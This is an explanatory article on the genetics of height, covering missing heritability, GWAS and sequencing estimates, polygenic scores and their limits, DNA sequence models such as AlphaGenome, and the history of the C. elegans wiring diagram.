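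The test has to be strict because so many SNPs are tested. At the usual cut-off of P < 0.05, testing a million SNPs unrelated to height would give about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in the genome, and accept an association only if its P value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

To have an even chance of detecting a SNP at this threshold, a study needs about 30/q² people, where q² is the share of the trait's variance that the SNP explains. A SNP that explains 0.1% of the variance needs about 30,000 people, one that explains 0.01% needs 300,000, and one that explains 0.001% needs 3 million. A study that is too small will miss real effects even if it is otherwise done well.

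### From one variant to 12,111

In 2007 Michael Weedon and colleagues published the first GWAS of height. They scanned nearly 5,000 people, found an association at the gene HMGA2, and confirmed it in about 19,000 more, according to *The role of height-associated loci identified in genome wide association studies*. The association explained about 0.3% of the variance in height. Three larger studies followed in 2008. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, they included more than 50,000 people in total and found 54 loci (places in the genome) that together explained about 5% of the variance.

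In autumn 2008, the journalist Brendan Maher named the shortfall "missing heritability". In *Personal genomes*, Maher (2008) discussed six places where it might be found. He took the tallest 5% of people to be 29 cm taller than the shortest 5% and estimated that genes should account for 27 cm of that difference, but the known variants accounted for only 6 cm. This is consistent with those variants explaining 5% of the variance in height. Variance is in squared units, so 5% of the variance corresponds to √0.05, or about 22%, of the spread, and 6 cm is about 21% of 29 cm.

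In *Nature* in 2009, Teri Manolio and colleagues compared how much of the heritability of different traits known loci explained. Five loci explained about half of the heritability of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. For Crohn's disease, 32 loci explained 20%. For type 2 diabetes, 18 explained 6%, and for height, 40 explained 5%. Many geneticists had begun these studies expecting that, for each disease, a few dozen common variants would explain several per cent apiece. Gibson (2012) wrote that the missing heritability had refuted that model.

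The later studies of height mostly repeated the same search with more people.

| Year | People | Independent associations | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 5,000, plus 19,000 to confirm | 1 | 0.3% |
| 2008 (three studies) | over 50,000 | 54 | about 5% |
| 2010 | 183,727 | 180 | about 10% |
| 2014 | about 250,000 | 697 | about 16% |
| 2018 | about 700,000 | 3,290 | about 25% |
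| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

*Novel Modulators of the Growth Hormone*, a review of growth genetics, reports the 2010 figures from the GIANT consortium. None of the 180 variants explained more than 0.11% of the variance in height. GIANT's researchers estimated that finding every remaining common variant with a similar effect size would raise the total explained to only about 16%. They were right that variants with effects of that size were running out, but there were thousands with smaller effects.

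*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies covering 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height. Each explains 0.003% of the variance in height on average. For a variant with a frequency of 50%, that is a little over half a millimetre per copy. Together, the variants explain 40% of the variance among people of European ancestry, who made up three quarters of the sample, and much less among other people.

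### Effects too small to detect

Jian Yang, Benyamin and colleagues worked out where much of the missing heritability was well before anyone could assemble 5 million people. In *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height* (2010), they estimated how much of the variation in height all the SNPs on the chip explained together, rather than trying to identify individual variants.

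They took 3,925 people, with no two more closely related than distant cousins. For each pair of people, j and k, they calculated a genetic similarity:

A_jk = average over all SNPs of (x_j − 2p)(x_k − 2p) / 2p(1 − p)

Here x is the number of copies of a given letter that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and p is how common that letter is in the population. Two people who both carry a rare letter score highly at that SNP, and two who differ score negatively. The average between strangers is always close to zero but varies slightly from pair to pair.

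If the SNPs matter, pairs with a slightly higher A should also be slightly closer in height. The expected squared difference in their heights is

2V_P − 2A_jk × V_SNP

where V_SNP is the variance that all the SNPs explain together. This is a straight line, so one can plot squared differences against A and read off both variances. With heights in standard units, Yang and colleagues found an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01. Halving these gives a V_P of 0.99 and a V_SNP of about 0.505, so the SNPs explain 51% of the variance. One pair says almost nothing, but 3,925 people make 7.7 million pairs. A more precise method gave their main estimate of 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points.

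The SNPs already on the chips explained about nine times as much as the validated discoveries. Yang and colleagues suggested that most of the rest of the 80% came from variants that the chips tracked poorly. Correcting for imperfect tracking raised the estimate to 54% if the variants that affect height resembled the SNPs on the chips. The estimate rose to 84%, with a standard error of 16 points, if those variants were all rarer, with the less common letter making up under 10% of copies. Yang and colleagues cautioned that this showed only that rarer variants could fill the gap.

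People with similar genomes might also come from the same places and eat the same food, which could confound the estimate, but adjusting for ancestry hardly changed the result. Yang (2011) again got about 45%, in 11,586 people, and found that each chromosome explained variance in proportion to its length, as expected if thousands of small effects were scattered along the genome. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* put the figure at 44.7% in 14,419 African-American adults, but still raised the concern that undetected relatives in such samples could bias the method.

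Yang's method had implied that the variance explained by a large enough GWAS would rise towards about 45% and then level off. The 2022 study tested this directly by looking for the variants themselves, and this is what happened. When Yengo and colleagues went from 2.5 million to 4 million people, the number of associations rose by 40% but the variance explained rose by less than 3 percentage points. Regions around the 12,111 variants, covering 21% of the genome, accounted for nearly all of the variance due to common SNPs. Regions drawn the same way around a random set of similar SNPs accounted for only about 27% of it.

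Even with the genome sequence, geneticists didn't know how many millimetres each variant adds to height. To learn that, they had to measure a very large number of people, and other traits may need even more. Yengo and colleagues estimate that a GWAS would need about 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) to get as far as theirs did for height.

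### Heritability that was never there

Common variants still left a gap between about 45% and 80%. Rare variants were one candidate. But the 80% might also be too high.

In 2012, Or Zuk, Eric Lander (who had compared the genome to an airliner's parts list) and two colleagues argued that interactions between genes could create what they called phantom heritability. Suppose a trait depends on the slowest of three processes in the body, as a factory's output depends on its slowest machine. A variant that speeds up one process then helps only people in whom that process is the slowest. Identical twins share the same combination of variants, so they are very alike in the trait, while fraternal twins are much less alike. Researchers using the twin formula would count this difference as additive heritability. Zuk and colleagues calculated that if Crohn's disease worked like this, interactions could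 account for 80% of its missing heritability.

Yang and colleagues had already dismissed interactions as irrelevant, since narrow-sense heritability excludes them by definition. Zuk's complaint was that interactions could still inflate estimates of it. On his account, geneticists were searching for additive effects that didn't exist. His calculation shows that interactions could inflate the estimates, but it isn't evidence that Crohn's disease, let alone height, depends on the slowest of three processes.

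Family studies can also overestimate heritability without any interaction between genes. Siblings share more of both their environment and their DNA than cousins do, so researchers who compare relatives of different degrees can mistake the effects of shared environment for those of shared DNA. Parents' genes may also affect their children without being passed on, for instance by influencing how much the parents read to them. Assortative mating makes distant relatives more alike than the usual rules of inheritance predict, which raises the estimate in this kind of study.

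Whole-genome sequencing offered a way to distinguish between these explanations. If rare variants accounted for the missing heritability, measuring them should recover it, but part of the gap would remain if family studies had overestimated heritability.

### The sequencing of 347,630 genomes

Earlier studies were too small to settle the matter. One with 25,465 genomes estimated the heritability of height at 68%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. A far larger study, *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used the genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million volunteers. *Nature* published it online in November 2025. Some of its authors work for Illumina, which sells sequencing machines.

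They applied a version of Yang's method to 40 million variants, including any whose rarer form made up more than 1 in 10,000 copies. They sorted the variants into eight groups by how common they were and how closely they were correlated with neighbouring variants. They then estimated the variance for each group separately, which allowed for rare variants having a different typical effect from common ones.

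For comparison, they estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Additive effects make relatives alike in proportion to the fraction of DNA they share, about 0.5 for siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. The model also included a term proportional to the square of that fraction, 0.25 for siblings and about 0.016 for first cousins. This term was meant to absorb interactions and some of the effects of a shared home, which should fade faster than additive effects as relatives become more distant. For height, education and fluid intelligence (a short reasoning test), they replaced it with a term for assortative mating.

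Across 34 traits, the sequence captured an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, though the share varied widely among traits. Common variants accounted for 68 percentage points of that average and rare ones (under 1% frequency) for the other 20.

| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from sequence | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alanine aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) | 14.8% | 19.0% | 129% |
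| Haemoglobin concentration | 27.2% | 27.2% | 100% |
| LDL cholesterol | 23.9% | 22.8% | 95% |
| Body mass index | 39.2% | 33.9% | 86% |
| Educational qualification | 40.9% | 34.7% | 85% |
| Fluid intelligence | 40.5% | 32.8% | 81% |
| Height | 88.2% | 70.9% | 80% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 59.7% | 40.3% | 68% |
| Number of children | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49% |
| Telomere length (the caps on chromosomes) | 37.7% | 12.7% | 34% |

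Nine of the 34 traits have a share above 100%, which is impossible and must come from error in the estimates. These nine pull up the average share. Dividing the average sequence estimate by the average estimate from relatives gives about 85%, which is not much different.

For 15 traits with fairly precise estimates, Wainschtein and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods and suggested that the heritability of these traits "may no longer be missing". Height is not one of them, because although the sequence accounts for 71% of its variance, up from 5% in 2008, the remaining gap of 17 points is far too large to be chance. The estimate also depends on the correction for assortative mating. A simpler estimator gave 86% for height before this correction and 70% after it.

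The 88% estimate has several limitations. The researchers started with 41 traits and kept those with detectable heritability from rare variants, so they have probably overstated how much rare variants matter in general. They left out the sex chromosomes and had too few people of other ancestries to repeat the analysis. Short-read sequencing handles long rearrangements of DNA badly, and the reference genome they used lacks the 8% that the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled in. When they added the rarest variants, estimates for most traits changed little, but the figure for number of children rose from 7.4% to 12.6%. They warned against relying on this result because adding those variants also produced negative heritability estimates for many traits, and heritability cannot be negative.

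The 88% depends just as much on the estimates from relatives, which are its denominator. The University of Queensland's *Nature versus nurture question addressed in landmark study* (2025) gives the heritability of BMI as 50% from family data and 35% from sequence data. By those figures, sequencing captured only 70% of the family estimate, not 86%. The higher family figure probably comes from a simpler model that attributes all resemblance between relatives to additive genetic effects.

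### Two victories from one study

Loic Yengo, who co-led both the sequencing study and the 2022 study of height, told the University of Queensland that the sequencing study answered an outstanding question about how far genomic methods could reproduce twin estimates in unrelated people. But the 88% figure compares the sequencing estimates with estimates from relatives other than twins in the UK Biobank. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* (2025) points out that these estimates from relatives are, on average, only about 60% as high as those from typical twin studies. People who believe in high heritability celebrated because sequencing had accounted for nearly all the heritability estimated from relatives, while their opponents celebrated because those estimates were so low.

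Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist at Harvard, belongs to the second camp, and he thinks even the sequence estimates may be too high for some traits. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* (2025), he argues that comparing unrelated people doesn't separate the effects of genes from those of environment. People whose ancestors lived in the same valley share some variants and may also share schools, jobs and diets. If the schools affect a trait, the method counts their effect as genetic. The same happens when parents' genes affect the home environment, because children inherit half of each parent's genes.

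Methods that work within families avoid most of this by using the randomness of inheritance. A child inherits one of the mother's two copies of each gene at random, so the copy inherited can't depend on where the family lives or which school the child attends. Siblings share half of their DNA only on average. Some pairs share nearer 45% and others nearer 55%, and sibling regression tests whether the pairs who share more are also more alike. Relatedness disequilibrium regression (RDR) compares people from different families while accounting for their parents' genomes, so that only the random part of inheritance remains.

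Alexander Young and colleagues applied RDR to 14 traits in Iceland in 2018. Yengo and colleagues applied sibling regression to another 14 in 2025, using data from the genetic testing company 23andMe. According to Gusev, the heritability estimates from both studies averaged about 30%, similar to the sequencing study's. He puts estimates based on more distant relatives at 41 to 42% and twin estimates for comparable traits at 50 to 60%, and concludes that twin estimates are roughly double the true additive heritability.

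The agreement at 30% is less solid than it looks, because the studies mostly covered different traits in different countries. Researchers have studied BMI by every method, and the estimates don't agree. RDR and sequencing give 29 to 34%, sibling regression 39 to 55%, and twins 65 to 75%. Sibling regression picks up interactions that RDR and sequencing miss, so Zuk may have been partly right about BMI. For height, Young and colleagues got 55% in Iceland, well below the 71% from sequencing and the 80% from twins.

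The sequencing study provides better evidence against the popular idea that rare variants explain the missing heritability. They accounted for about 6% of the variance of a typical trait, which is too little to close a gap of 20 or 30 percentage points between genomic and twin estimates, unless the very rarest variants contribute far more than anyone has been able to detect.

Education and intelligence are the hardest cases. Gusev traces how the estimates for both shrank as Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for ancestry and birthplace:

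- no adjustment: 48 to 61%
- adjusted for ancestry: 40 to 43%
- adjusted for broad areas of birth as well: 38 to 40%
- adjusted for 100 areas of birth: 32 to 34%

The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height. Height has very little to do with where people grow up or move, unlike schooling, which is strongly related to both. Nobody knows whether 100 areas are enough, or whether such a fine correction also removes some real genetic effect.

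In 2018 Augustine Kong and colleagues studied genetic variants that Icelandic parents carried but had not passed on to their children. These variants had about 30% as much effect on the children's education as the variants the children inherited. An untransmitted variant can't act inside the child, so it must work through the home or reflect something else the family shares. A sibling regression with about 80,000 pairs estimated the heritability of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 points. That result is consistent with anything from zero to about 26%, so it is hard to reconcile with the 35% from sequencing, but it doesn't show that genes are irrelevant to education.

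Measurement error, by contrast, lowers heritability estimates, because it adds to V_P without adding to V_A. The UK Biobank's intelligence test takes two minutes, and Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate that its reliability is only 0.61. Correcting for this would raise the heritability of intelligence in this study to about 55%. But measurement error can't explain why white blood cell counts, which laboratories measure well, also come out far less heritable here than in twin studies. Nor can choice of partner, since people don't choose partners by their white blood cell counts. Gusev would say that identical twins have more similar lives than the formula allows. He may be right, but it's not obvious what kind of similar treatment would affect a blood count.

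### From a share of variance to a cause

Even if everyone settled these disputes and agreed that the genome accounts for 71% of the variance in height, that figure would not show which variants make people taller. Yang's method attributed 45% of the variance to common SNPs without identifying any that affect height. The sequencing study found 12,129 individual associations across its 34 traits, 886 of them with rare variants. On average, these associations explained 31% of the heritability due to common variants and 11% of the heritability due to rare ones. The rest comes from variants whose effects are still too small to locate.

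An association also doesn't show that a SNP itself affects height, because any of the neighbouring variants inherited with it might be responsible. The 12,111 height variants fall into 7,209 regions with an average length of about 90,000 letters. Up to 31% of the SNPs lie more than 50,000 letters from any gene. They may mark DNA that regulates a distant gene, but their position doesn't show which gene, or in which cells.

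Yengo and colleagues found that a sample of about 250,000 people was enough to identify the broad groups of genes involved in height, and that increasing the sample to 5 million hardly changed those groups. Associations also cluster near genes already linked to disorders of skeletal growth. But Yengo and colleagues still describe identifying the genes responsible, and how they influence height, as "a key bottleneck".

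The densest cluster lies near ACAN, a gene for a protein that gives cartilage its springiness. Doctors already knew that damage to this gene causes short stature. Yengo and colleagues found 25 separate associations with height within 100,000 letters of one another. Part of the signal comes from a stretch of DNA that repeats a different number of times in different people, but the rest most likely comes from several variants that each have their own effect. Some may change the protein, and others how much of it the cells make. Finding out what each variant does requires altering them one at a time in growing cartilage.

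## Predicting one person from a genome

Geneticists can predict a person's height from DNA without knowing what any of the variants do. To calculate a polygenic score, they multiply the number of copies a person carries of each variant by that variant's estimated effect, then add up the results:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is 0, 1 or 2, and each β is an effect per copy, estimated from a GWAS. Someone with two copies of a variant that adds 0.6 mm and one copy of a variant that subtracts 0.4 mm scores 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 mm. Real scores work the same way, with thousands or millions of terms.

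People tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so a GWAS may pick up the same effect at two of them, and a score that added both estimates would count it twice. Yengo and colleagues therefore estimated the effects jointly. They built one score from the 12,111 SNPs that had passed the significance threshold and another from about 1.1 million SNPs, most of which had not passed it.

In about 28,600 people of European ancestry who were not in the GWAS, the smaller score explained 40% of the variance in height and the larger one 45%, after adjusting height for age, sex and ancestry. These percentages are the squared correlations between each score and adjusted height. *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height* (2026) reports about 46%, using tens of millions of variants from whole genomes.

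### How tall, give or take?

Suppose height has a standard deviation of 7 cm among people of the same sex. Without DNA data, the best guess for everyone is the average, and 95% of people are within about 14 cm of it. A genetic score that explains 40% of the variance leaves 60% unexplained, so the remaining standard deviation is 7 × √0.6, or about 5.4 cm. The 95% range narrows only to about ±11 cm. A man with a predicted height of 178 cm could still be 168 or 188 cm tall.

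Better scores will narrow the range only modestly. A score that explains 46% of the variation in height leaves a range of ±10 cm. A perfect additive score that captured all of the 71% found by whole-genome sequencing would still leave about ±7 cm.

Errors of several centimetres in predicted height are therefore normal and don't mean that a person's genome is unusual. *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* used a genetic score that explained 32% of the variance in height, and compared 158,951 people with a simulation in which genetic effects simply add up. Only 244 of them differed from their predicted height by more than the simulation allowed for.

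The average of the parents' heights predicts a child's adult height about as well as the score, which comes from a GWAS of 5.4 million people. In 981 families in the UK Biobank, Yengo and colleagues found that this average explained 44% of the variance in adult height. Combining it with the score explained 55%, because the score differs between siblings, while the parents' average gives the same prediction for every child of the same sex. The combination narrows the range to about ±9 cm.

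### From a score to a risk

People either get a disease or they don't, so geneticists have to convert a disease score into a probability. They usually assume that everyone has a liability, an unmeasured total of genetic and other risks that follows a bell curve across the population, and that people above some threshold become ill. If 10% of people get the disease in their lifetime, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

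Suppose a score explains 10% of the variance in liability. A person whose score is z standard deviations above average has an expected liability of √0.1 × z, and the remaining standard deviation is √0.9. The risk is the chance of ending up above the threshold:

risk = 1 − Φ((1.28 − 0.316z) / 0.949)

where Φ(a) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a standard deviations from its centre.

| Score (standard deviations from average) | People with a lower score | Lifetime risk |
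|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 2% |
| −1 | 16% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| +1 | 84% | 15% |
| +2 | 98% | 25% |

The person in the bottom row has eleven times the risk of the person in the top row but will still probably never get the disease. Screening only the tenth of the population with the highest scores would miss 78% of cases, even though that group's risk would be about 22%, more than double the average.

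Real scores for well-studied diseases are about this good. In 2019 Nasim Mavaddat and colleagues tested a breast cancer score based on 313 variants. Each extra standard deviation in the score multiplied the odds of the disease by 1.61. When a woman with breast cancer was compared with a woman without it, the woman with cancer had the higher score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Mavaddat's team estimated a lifetime risk of about 33% for the 1% of women with the highest scores, which is high enough to affect decisions about screening.

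On a 2023 score for coronary artery disease by Aniruddh Patel and colleagues, each additional standard deviation corresponded to 2.14 times the odds of disease. Collins's imaginary patient John had 2.5 times the usual risk of heart disease, and real scores now give some people a similar relative risk. The schizophrenia score that Vassily Trubetskoy and colleagues published in 2022 explained about 7% of the variance in liability. People with scores in the top 1% had 5.6 times the odds of everyone else, but since only about 1% of people develop schizophrenia, their absolute risk was still about 5%.

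### Siblings and other ancestries

Yengo and colleagues' 12,111-SNP score explained 40% of the variance in height across the population but only 33% of the variance between siblings. Much of the drop probably comes from regional differences in environment, the influence of parents' genes on the home, and assortative mating, which also complicate heritability estimates. These can inflate a variant's apparent effect across the population, but they add little to the differences between siblings. The smaller DNA differences between siblings need not lower the percentage on their own, because siblings also differ less in height than strangers do.

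The loss is much larger for education. Aysu Okbay and colleagues published a score in 2022 that explained 12 to 16% of the variance in years of schooling. When they adjusted for the parents' scores, the association fell by roughly half. The variance explained is proportional to the square of the association, so it fell to about a quarter of the original percentage.

Scores are also less accurate in people whose ancestry differs from that of the GWAS participants. Yengo and colleagues' score explained 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10 to 20% in the other groups. The lowest figure was 9.4%, among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank. When a score explains 10% of the variance, the 95% range is ±13 cm, which is hardly narrower than the range without a score.

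The evidence mostly suggests that the same genes affect height in different populations. Yengo and colleagues found similar effect sizes across ancestries, and the regions they had mapped accounted for more than 90% of the common-variant heritability in every group. They attribute differences in prediction accuracy between populations to differences in how common the variants are and in which neighbouring variants people inherit together.

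Suppose Europeans always inherit two neighbouring SNPs, A and B, together, but only B affects height, adding 1 mm per copy. A score that counts A instead of B works just as well in Europeans. In a population where many people carry A without B, the same score overestimates those people's height. African populations are older and more genetically diverse, and their neighbouring variants are less tightly correlated, so proxies chosen in Europeans often fail there.

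More data from the population being predicted helps. A score built from 453 SNPs, found in about 290,000 people of mostly African ancestry, explained 8.5% of the variance in people of African ancestry. A score built from 9,863 SNPs found in 4 million Europeans explained 6 to 7%. Extending the African-ancestry score to all 1.1 million SNPs raised the variance explained to about 15%.

### Prediction without a mechanism

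In Europe, a score based on variant A predicts just as well as one based on variant B. A score's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anyone knows which variants affect the trait, and even weaker evidence that anyone knows how they act.

Even when researchers find the right variant, it usually lies outside the protein-coding sequence. Diagnostics World's *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that in the sequencing study of 34 traits, non-coding variants accounted for 79% of the heritability due to rare variants. Such a variant may act only in certain cells and only during a few years of childhood, so researchers would have to study those cells at that age to see its effect.

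R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that many small genetic effects would add up to a smooth spread of heights, but he didn't need to explain where all those effects came from. In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation for why so many variants affect each trait. Their omnigenic model divides the genes active in a tissue into core genes, whose products act directly on the trait, and peripheral genes, which affect it only by changing the activity of core genes. Because genes regulate one another through dense networks, a variant that alters almost any active gene will also slightly alter the activity of core genes.

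*Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* summarises the model as having at least 100 active genes for every core gene. With that many, the peripheral genes can easily explain more of a trait's variance in total than the core genes do. If 100 core genes each explained 0.1% of the variance and 10,000 peripheral genes each explained 0.004%, the core genes would explain 10% in total and the peripheral genes 40%, even though each core gene would explain 25 times as much as a peripheral one.

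Under the model, each disease has a fairly small set of core genes. Naomi Wray and colleagues replied in 2018 that this might underestimate how complex common diseases are, and that the search for core genes shouldn't guide the design of experiments. The model is also hard to refute because there is no agreed test for whether a gene acts "directly".

Another explanation is that many traits combine several processes, each with its own genes. Diabetes, for instance, depends on body fat, on fats in the blood and on the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a paper by proponents of the omnigenic model, accepts this but argues that it can't be the whole answer. The level of urate, a waste product in the blood, is about as simple as a trait can be, yet it is highly polygenic. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show whether the regulatory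 network or something else makes simple traits polygenic.

The map of height is also evidence against taking "omni" literally, to mean that every part of the genome affects every trait. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, an earlier review, describes height as so polygenic that most stretches of 100,000 letters seem to contribute. Yengo and colleagues instead traced nearly all of the common-variant signal to 21% of the genome. Those regions were not especially important for BMI, so they aren't simply places where variants affect every trait. But the 7,209 regions could still involve thousands of genes, as Boyle and colleagues would expect, so the map is consistent with the network explanation.

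### Models that read the sequence

A polygenic score can't use a variant that nobody in the GWAS carried. Models trained on DNA sequence can at least make a prediction for such a variant, because they take the sequence itself as input.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome takes a stretch of DNA 1 million letters long and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how much RNA different cells make from each gene and which parts of the DNA are open. To assess a variant, researchers run the model once on each version of the sequence and compare the outputs. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model matched or beat the best competing model in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects.

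One of these tests used variants known to be associated with a gene's expression. Given one variant that raises expression and one that lowers it, AlphaGenome ranks them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the best earlier model. Its predicted effects had a correlation of about 0.5 with the measured ones. Most of that came from predicting the direction correctly. When Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects, the correlation fell to 0.1. The correlation was much higher, at 0.73, for variants the model predicted would have unusually large effects, and lower for variants far from the gene they regulate.

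Avsec and colleagues also applied AlphaGenome to 18,537 groups of neighbouring variants from GWAS, each likely to contain a causal variant. At a threshold that gave the right direction 80% of the time in the expression test, it made a confident prediction for at least one variant in 49% of the groups. A more cautious method, which weighted each variant by its probability of being causal, reduced this to 11%. These predictions are useful hypotheses about what GWAS hits do, but they still need to be tested.

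Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, was trained only on DNA, using 9 trillion base pairs from across the living world (*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2026). It learns to predict the next letter in a sequence, so a mutation that makes the sequence much less probable under the model is likely to be one that natural selection has removed. A news report, *Evo 2 Trained on 128,000 Genomes Can Now Design Bacterial-Scale DNA* (2026), gives an accuracy of over 90% on mutations in the breast cancer gene BRCA1. The report doesn't give the share of those mutations that were harmless, which is the accuracy a model would get by labelling every mutation harmless.

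A mutation that evolution tends to remove doesn't necessarily increase or decrease a gene's activity in a given cell. In *BEND 2.0*, Bjerregaard, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) tested this with experiments that attach short pieces of DNA to a gene whose output is easy to measure. Evo 2 correctly filled in 55% of the letters in these pieces, but its scores for mutations correlated at only 0.045 with their measured effects. Newer models of this kind compare aligned genomes from many species, and *RAGenome* (2026) describes one of them, GPN-Star, as the best available on a wide range of variant tests.

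AlphaGenome did much better than Evo 2 in these experiments, but it was less accurate when the effect depended on context. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with a mutation's average effect in two cell types, 0.40 with the difference in effect between the cell types, and 0.26 with the change in effect when a nearby letter was different. Ignoring the predicted interactions hardly reduced its overall accuracy. Adding up separate effects can therefore give accurate predictions even when the variants interact, which is one reason we can learn so little about mechanism from accurate scores.

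### Differences between people

A sequence model could in principle predict from a person's whole genome how active each of their genes is. In 2023, *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* tested four models on 421 people and found that they explained little of the variation between individuals and often got the direction of the differences wrong. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* found the same problem in 839 people.

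The models had learned mostly by comparing different genes within a single reference genome. That is good training for predicting which genes are active in the liver, but the differences between two people's copies of the same gene are far subtler, and the training data included no examples of them.

AlphaGenome has reduced the problem. In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) tested it on 300 genes in 953 people, counting each gene separately in each tissue. Its predictions correlated positively with measured expression in 72% of cases, compared with 45% for Enformer, an older DeepMind model. For one gene, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome. But simple statistical models trained on the same people's measurements usually did better than AlphaGenome.

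Two research groups gave Enformer that kind of training, using personal genomes paired with measured gene activity. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) raised its average correlation across people left out of training from 0.06 to 0.28. That matched the simple linear models, which already come close to the limit set by the heritability due to common variants near the gene. When they trained on Europeans and tested on Yoruba people from Nigeria, the correlation was 0.17. They attribute the drop mainly to the model's failure to identify the causal variants, the same problem that polygenic scores have.

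The extra training didn't improve predictions for genes left out of it. Rastogi and colleagues found that they could freeze most of the network during training with very little loss in performance, so the model had probably learned the effects of particular variants without improving its general rules for reading DNA. In *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026) also found no improvement for unseen genes, using a different version of Enformer. Increasing the number of training genes from about 300 to 11,000 didn't help, nor did using sequences four times as long. The models would probably do no better with a mutation that appears for the first time in one patient, where no GWAS can help and doctors most need a prediction.

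## The worm's wiring diagram: what it records, explains and omits

Sydney Brenner had helped work out how genes carry information, and in the early 1960s he decided to use the same genetic methods to study the nervous system. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), he wanted an animal that bred easily, behaved in interesting ways and was small enough for an electron microscope to show every synapse. The fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex, and slime moulds have no neurons. In 1963 he wrote to a worm specialist in California to ask for some *C. elegans*. The first worm his technician sliced gave poor pictures because it was a dauer, a larva with a thick skin for surviving hard times. Brenner asked him to try again, and an adult worm gave clear pictures.

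Brenner hoped that a wiring diagram would let him separate two problems: how genes build a nervous system, and how the nervous system produces behaviour. He planned to collect mutants that behaved oddly and look for changes in their wiring, so he needed the normal wiring for comparison. He didn't expect the diagram to be enough by itself, but he insisted that it be complete. "There are no other wires," he liked to say, "we know *all* the wires!" If the diagram were incomplete, a sceptic could always explain a result by proposing a connection that the anatomists had missed.

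### Slicing the worm

*The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes how the map was made. Nichol Thomson cut worms crosswise into slices about 50 nanometres thick. At that thickness, a whole worm would make some 20,000 slices. John White built a computer system to trace the neurons from slice to slice, but with only 64 kilobytes of memory it couldn't handle the job, so he and Eileen Southgate did most of the tracing by hand on about 8,000 photographic prints. They marked each neuron's cross-section with a coloured number, followed the number from print to print, and noted every synapse. A synapse between two neurons should be recorded once for each neuron, so they rechecked any recorded only once. The project took 15 years.

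No series of slices covered an entire worm, so the researchers combined series from several worms into one diagram. This was possible because worms are so alike that the same neuron can be recognised in each. The nerve ring, a dense bundle of fibres around the throat that is the nearest thing the worm has to a brain, came mainly from an old hermaphrodite. The researchers checked it against a larva in its last stage before adulthood. For one stretch towards the rear, they had slices only from a male.

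White and colleagues sorted the 302 neurons into 118 classes. They counted about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 neuromuscular junctions, where a neuron connects to a muscle. Pairs of neurons joined by chemical synapses typically had about five, though many had only one and the maximum was 19.

### Three revisions

Researchers had been using the map for 25 years when Varshney, Chen and colleagues judged the published versions "neither accurate nor complete" in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011). These versions lacked details for 58 of the motor neurons (neurons that drive muscles) in the nerve cord along the belly. Some earlier studies had filled such gaps by assuming that a few well-mapped neurons were typical of the others. Varshney and colleagues recovered most of the missing connections from White's prints and handwritten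 notes, and took new pictures of his original slices for the rest. They also reconciled the records of 561 synapses.

They added or changed more than 3,000 contacts, about a third of their new total. That total comprised 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 neuromuscular junctions. They estimated that the diagram was still only about 90% complete. Around 5% of the chemical synapses were missing, and probably many gap junctions, which are hard to see in electron micrographs.

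The next revision appeared in 2019, 33 years after the map that most people already called complete. Albert Einstein College of Medicine announced it in *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System* (2019). Scott Emmons, who led the work, had written in 2015 that the 1986 paper gave the complete set of connections. Hou's *Biologists Create New Maps of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons* later quoted him as saying, "We just had fragments of the worm's wiring."

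*Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (Cook, Jarrell and colleagues, 2019) maps the connections in both sexes, including those to the muscles and other organs. It also corrects earlier mistakes. White and Southgate had mixed up the fibres of two neurons, DVB and PVT, and had switched a left-hand neuron with its right-hand partner at slice 1,656 of one worm. The paper reclassifies three classes of motor neurons as interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons, and three classes of interneurons as motor neurons.

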